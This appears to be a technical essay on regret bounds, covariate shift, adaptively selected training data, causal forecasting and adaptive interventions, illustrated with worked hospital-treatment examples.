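Online learning theory bounds a learner's regret instead of its error. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an action, such as a treatment or a prediction, and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action over the same rounds. Regret bounds do not require a stable P(Y|X). The losses may follow any pattern, even one chosen by an adversary to make the learner fail.

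EXP3 is a standard algorithm for learners that observe only the loss of the action they picked. With k actions, its expected regret over T rounds is at most √(7Tk ln k). For two actions, this bound is 31 over 100 rounds and 312 over 10,000, so the bound on average regret per round falls from 0.31 to 0.03. Regret can be low even when losses are high, since every learner has zero regret if every action always has a loss of 1.

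Dynamic regret compares the learner's total loss with the loss from choosing the best action in each round. Suppose treatment A has a loss of 0 per week for 50 weeks and then 1 per week for 50 weeks, while treatment B has the reverse. Using either treatment throughout gives a total loss of 50. A learner whose total loss is also 50 has no ordinary regret, but its dynamic regret is 50 because switching from A to B after week 50 would have given a total loss of 0.

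No algorithm can keep dynamic regret low under arbitrary changes. If a coin flip determines each week which of two treatments has a loss of 0 and which has a loss of 1, every learner loses 0.5 a week on average, while the best sequence of treatments has no loss. Bounds on dynamic regret therefore need a limit on the changes. Suk and Kpotufe (2020), in *Self-Tuning Bandits over Unknown Covariate-Shifts*, describe earlier work that expresses this limit as either the number of shifts or a budget for their total size.

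### When actions change later costs

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that regret loses much of its meaning when the learner's actions affect later costs. Suppose a hospital chooses each week between keeping patients until they have recovered and discharging them early. Early discharge saves a little now, but some patients come back the following week, which makes either choice cost more that week.

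| Previous action | Cost of A now | Cost of B now |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A hospital that always chooses B has a loss of 0.6 a week after the first week. Ordinary regret compares this with the loss from choosing A in the same weeks, after the same earlier discharges, which would have been 0.7. The hospital therefore has no regret in the long run. Yet if it had always chosen A, its loss would have been 0.2 a week, or about 40 less over 100 weeks.

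Always choosing A has an ordinary regret of 0.1 a week, because B would have given a lower loss each week if nothing else had changed. An algorithm that minimises ordinary regret may therefore learn the worse habit. Arora and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a learner is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

Policy regret compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had played another action from the start, including the effect of everyone's reactions. Always choosing B has a policy regret of about 0.4 a week, and always choosing A has none. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether having no policy regret implies having no ordinary regret. Always choosing A is a counterexample, since it does have ordinary regret. DAgger can still use ordinary regret because its policies only need to agree with the expert in the states they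 visited.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every possible reaction. Suppose the hospital has two treatments. It must pick one of them first with probability at least one half. If that treatment does permanent harm, so that the loss is 1 in every later week whatever the hospital does, the hospital's expected loss is at least half the number of remaining weeks. Starting with the other treatment would have led to no loss. The ordinary regret is zero, because both treatments have the same loss in every week.

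The situation improves if costs depend only on the current action and the previous m actions. The learner can then repeat each action for a block of τ rounds and treat the block's average cost as a single result. If R(J) bounds its ordinary regret over J rounds, its policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the regret over T/τ blocks of τ rounds each. The second accounts for the first m rounds of each block, when actions from earlier blocks still affect the costs, and the third accounts for an incomplete final block.

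In the discharge example, m is 1. With EXP3 and blocks of 16 rounds, the bound on policy regret over 10,000 rounds is about 0.19 per round. Over a million rounds, with blocks of 74, it is about 0.04 per round. A hospital that decides once a week would need 192 years to complete 10,000 rounds, so the guarantee is better suited to software that makes many quick decisions than to hospital policy.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also assumes that an opponent responds only to the learner's most recent policies. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory but requires the total size of the reaction to be at most proportional to √T. The basic version of performative prediction also accounts for the population's response to each model, but it assumes that the population has no memory of earlier models.

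The comparison can also include strategies that respond to events. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proves that guarantees of this kind need limits on both sides' memory and on how much the comparison strategy changes over time. One example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Players who minimise ordinary regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. If both start by cooperating and then copy the other's previous move, they earn 0.6 each.

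### Choosing treatments while the patients change

Suk and Kpotufe's bound assumes that covariate shift holds throughout the sequence. For example, patients arrive at a hospital one at a time, and the hospital sees each patient's inputs, chooses one of K treatments and observes only that treatment's result. Outside events change the mix of patients at unknown times, but each treatment's average result for a given input stays the same, and treating one patient does not affect who arrives next. The bound limits regret since the latest shift, measured against choosing the best treatment for each patient.

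Suk and Kpotufe measure each shift by a transfer exponent γ, defined so that in every region of inputs of width r, the share of old patients is at least a constant times r^γ times the share of new patients. The exponent is 0 if the density ratio has an upper limit, and infinite if some new patients lie outside the range of the old ones.

For example, suppose the new patients' blood readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, while the old patients' had density 2x. The region from 0 to 0.01 contains 1% of the new patients but only 0.01% of the old, and γ is 1. The average squared weight is infinite, so Cortes, Mansour and Mohri's bounds for importance weighting do not help.

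With one input, and no assumption about how clearly the best treatment beats the others, results from n old patients are roughly as useful as results from n^(3/(3+γ)) new ones, ignoring constants and logarithms. So results from 10,000 old patients are as useful as those from 10,000 new ones if γ is 0, 1,000 if γ is 1, and 100 if γ is 3.

After several shifts, a weighted average of the exponents replaces γ. Unlike a chained bound, this bound therefore does not get worse merely because there have been many shifts. It is close to the best possible, since it matches known lower limits for classification under covariate shift. Learning is still slow when there are many inputs. With ten inputs and the same weak assumptions, halving the average regret requires about 4,000 times as many patients.

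For each new patient, the algorithm looks at earlier patients with similar inputs, using a wider range of inputs where there are few such patients. It drops any treatment that has done clearly worse in that range and chooses at random among the rest. This works across shifts, without trying to detect them, because an old result is still informative about a new patient with the same inputs. If an intervention changed the treatments' effects, a treatment the algorithm had dropped might become the best one, and the algorithm would not detect this. Suk and Kpotufe say their guarantee holds only under mild changes of this kind.

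### Training data that the algorithm selects

A learner may also choose its own training data while the population stays the same, as in active learning and self-training. In *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data*, Rodemann and Bailie (2025) bound the difference between a model's error on a sample chosen this way and its error in the population.

These guarantees assume that the first sample is random, and they relate three distributions: the population, the first sample, and the sample after T rounds of changes. If the first sample is within distance β₀ of the population, and the algorithm has moved the sample by at most β_T, the final sample is within β₀ + β_T of the population. A loss that changes smoothly as records move then has a similar average on the final sample and the population.

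Suppose a hospital starts with 1,000 random records and adds ten self-labelled ones per round. If no two records are more than 1 apart, and moving a record by 1 changes its loss by at most 1, the additions contribute at most 0.048 to the bound after five rounds and 0.091 after ten. If the hospital will accept no more than 0.05 from this source, it must stop after five rounds. Rodemann and Bailie's bounds hold at every round, so they provide such stopping rules.

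The approach requires no feedback about whether the added labels are right. Its conditions concern the algorithm, which the hospital can check, rather than the unverifiable new data. But the bound is loose when the labels are good. Adding correctly labelled random records would bring the sample closer to the population, yet they would count as further distortion in the bound. The other part of the bound, β₀, shrinks slowly when each record contains many variables.

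Rodemann and Bailie explicitly exclude populations that change. Their bounds cover a hospital that selects which records to label, but not one that uses the resulting model to change treatments. The confidence sets for designed proteins address the opposite case, in which the training records come from a fixed distribution and the model influences the test input.

### Forecasts under an intervention

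Interventions on a time series can turn a small statistical error into a large causal one. *Causal Forecasting* (Vankadara, Faller and colleagues, 2021) studies autoregressive models, which predict the next value of a series from a weighted sum of recent values. The model is fitted only to the undisturbed series, but must then predict the next value after an intervention sets one recent value independently of the others. If there are no hidden common causes, this is covariate shift, because the next value still depends on the past in the same way.

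Suppose a patient's blood sugar deviates from normal today by 0.9 times yesterday's deviation plus noise, and the deviation has variance 1. A model that instead gives a weight of 0.8 to yesterday's deviation and 0.1 to the previous day's has a mean squared error only 0.002 above the unavoidable noise, because the two earlier values are usually similar. If a doctor sets yesterday's value independently of the day before, the excess is 0.02, ten times as large.

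Vankadara and colleagues prove that the difference between the causal and statistical errors is at most

(2κ − 1) × (statistical error − noise variance)

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of covariances between values at different times. It grows as successive values become more alike. When neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, as here, κ is 19 and the multiplier is 37. With a correlation of 0.99, the multiplier is 397. Some series come close to this limit, so no much tighter bound can hold without more information.

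Their finite-sample bound multiplies the model's observed error, including the unavoidable noise, by 2κ. In the blood sugar example the noise variance is 0.19, so the bound is at least 7.2, whereas always predicting the normal level would have an error of only 1.

Vankadara and colleagues average the error over intervention values drawn from the series' usual range. A doctor who responds to the latest reading or tries an unusually high dose would not choose values this way. The bounds are so large partly because they require no data from any intervention.

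### Experiments that the learner chooses

A learner that can carry out its own interventions gets better information. Xu and Zhang prove a guarantee for their algorithm FOCUS, which uses an adaptive sequence of targeted interventions. In each round, the learner either observes a system or sets one variable to a chosen value, then receives one new sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must eventually stop with the correct causal graph and with the strength of every direct effect accurate to within ε.

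After each sample, FOCUS works as follows:

1. It finds the causal model that best fits all the data so far.
2. It finds the rival model that would be hardest to tell apart from this one. A rival has a different graph, or at least one effect that differs by ε or more.
3. It gives more weight to interventions under which the two models predict different results.
4. It stops if the accumulated evidence against every rival is strong enough. Otherwise it chooses the next intervention according to the weights, but first repeats any that it has used fewer than √t times by round t.

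Choosing interventions adaptively does not invalidate the guarantee, because the same unknown equations govern every round. Setting a variable replaces only its own equation, so a result from one intervention is evidence about the effects of others. The stopping rule also accounts for repeated checking by allotting round t an error probability of 6δ/(π²t²), which sums to δ over all rounds. For δ = 0.05, this probability is 0.030 in the first round and 0.0003 in the tenth.

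Xu and Zhang also prove a minimum number of samples that any such method needs. Suppose the learner already knows that X affects Y and that both variables have noise with variance 1, and it must estimate the strength of the effect to within 0.07. If it can set X anywhere from −2 to 2, it needs at least about 68 samples on average for 95% confidence and 176 for 99.9%. Restricting X to values from −1 to 1 would quadruple both numbers. Extreme values are the most informative in these models, so FOCUS uses only the two ends of each permitted range.

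The number of samples FOCUS needs grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, which is the best possible rate, though the constant factor may be much larger than the minimum. Xu and Zhang compared FOCUS with random interventions and two other adaptive methods in simulations with five to seven variables. In their main setting, with six variables, FOCUS improved slightly more slowly at first but soon overtook all three. The graph was often correct well before the effect strengths were accurate.

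The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that effects are linear, noise is normally distributed, and there are no hidden common causes. The learner must know bounds on the effects and the noise, and the proof assumes that the learner can solve two difficult optimisation problems exactly. Each sample must be independent of earlier ones once the intervention is chosen, so one patient's response cannot depend on what happened to earlier patients.

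FOCUS bounds errors in the causal model and the time needed to learn it, but not the harm done during learning. It keeps returning to every intervention, so by round 10,000 it will have used each one at least about 100 times, including any that hurt patients.
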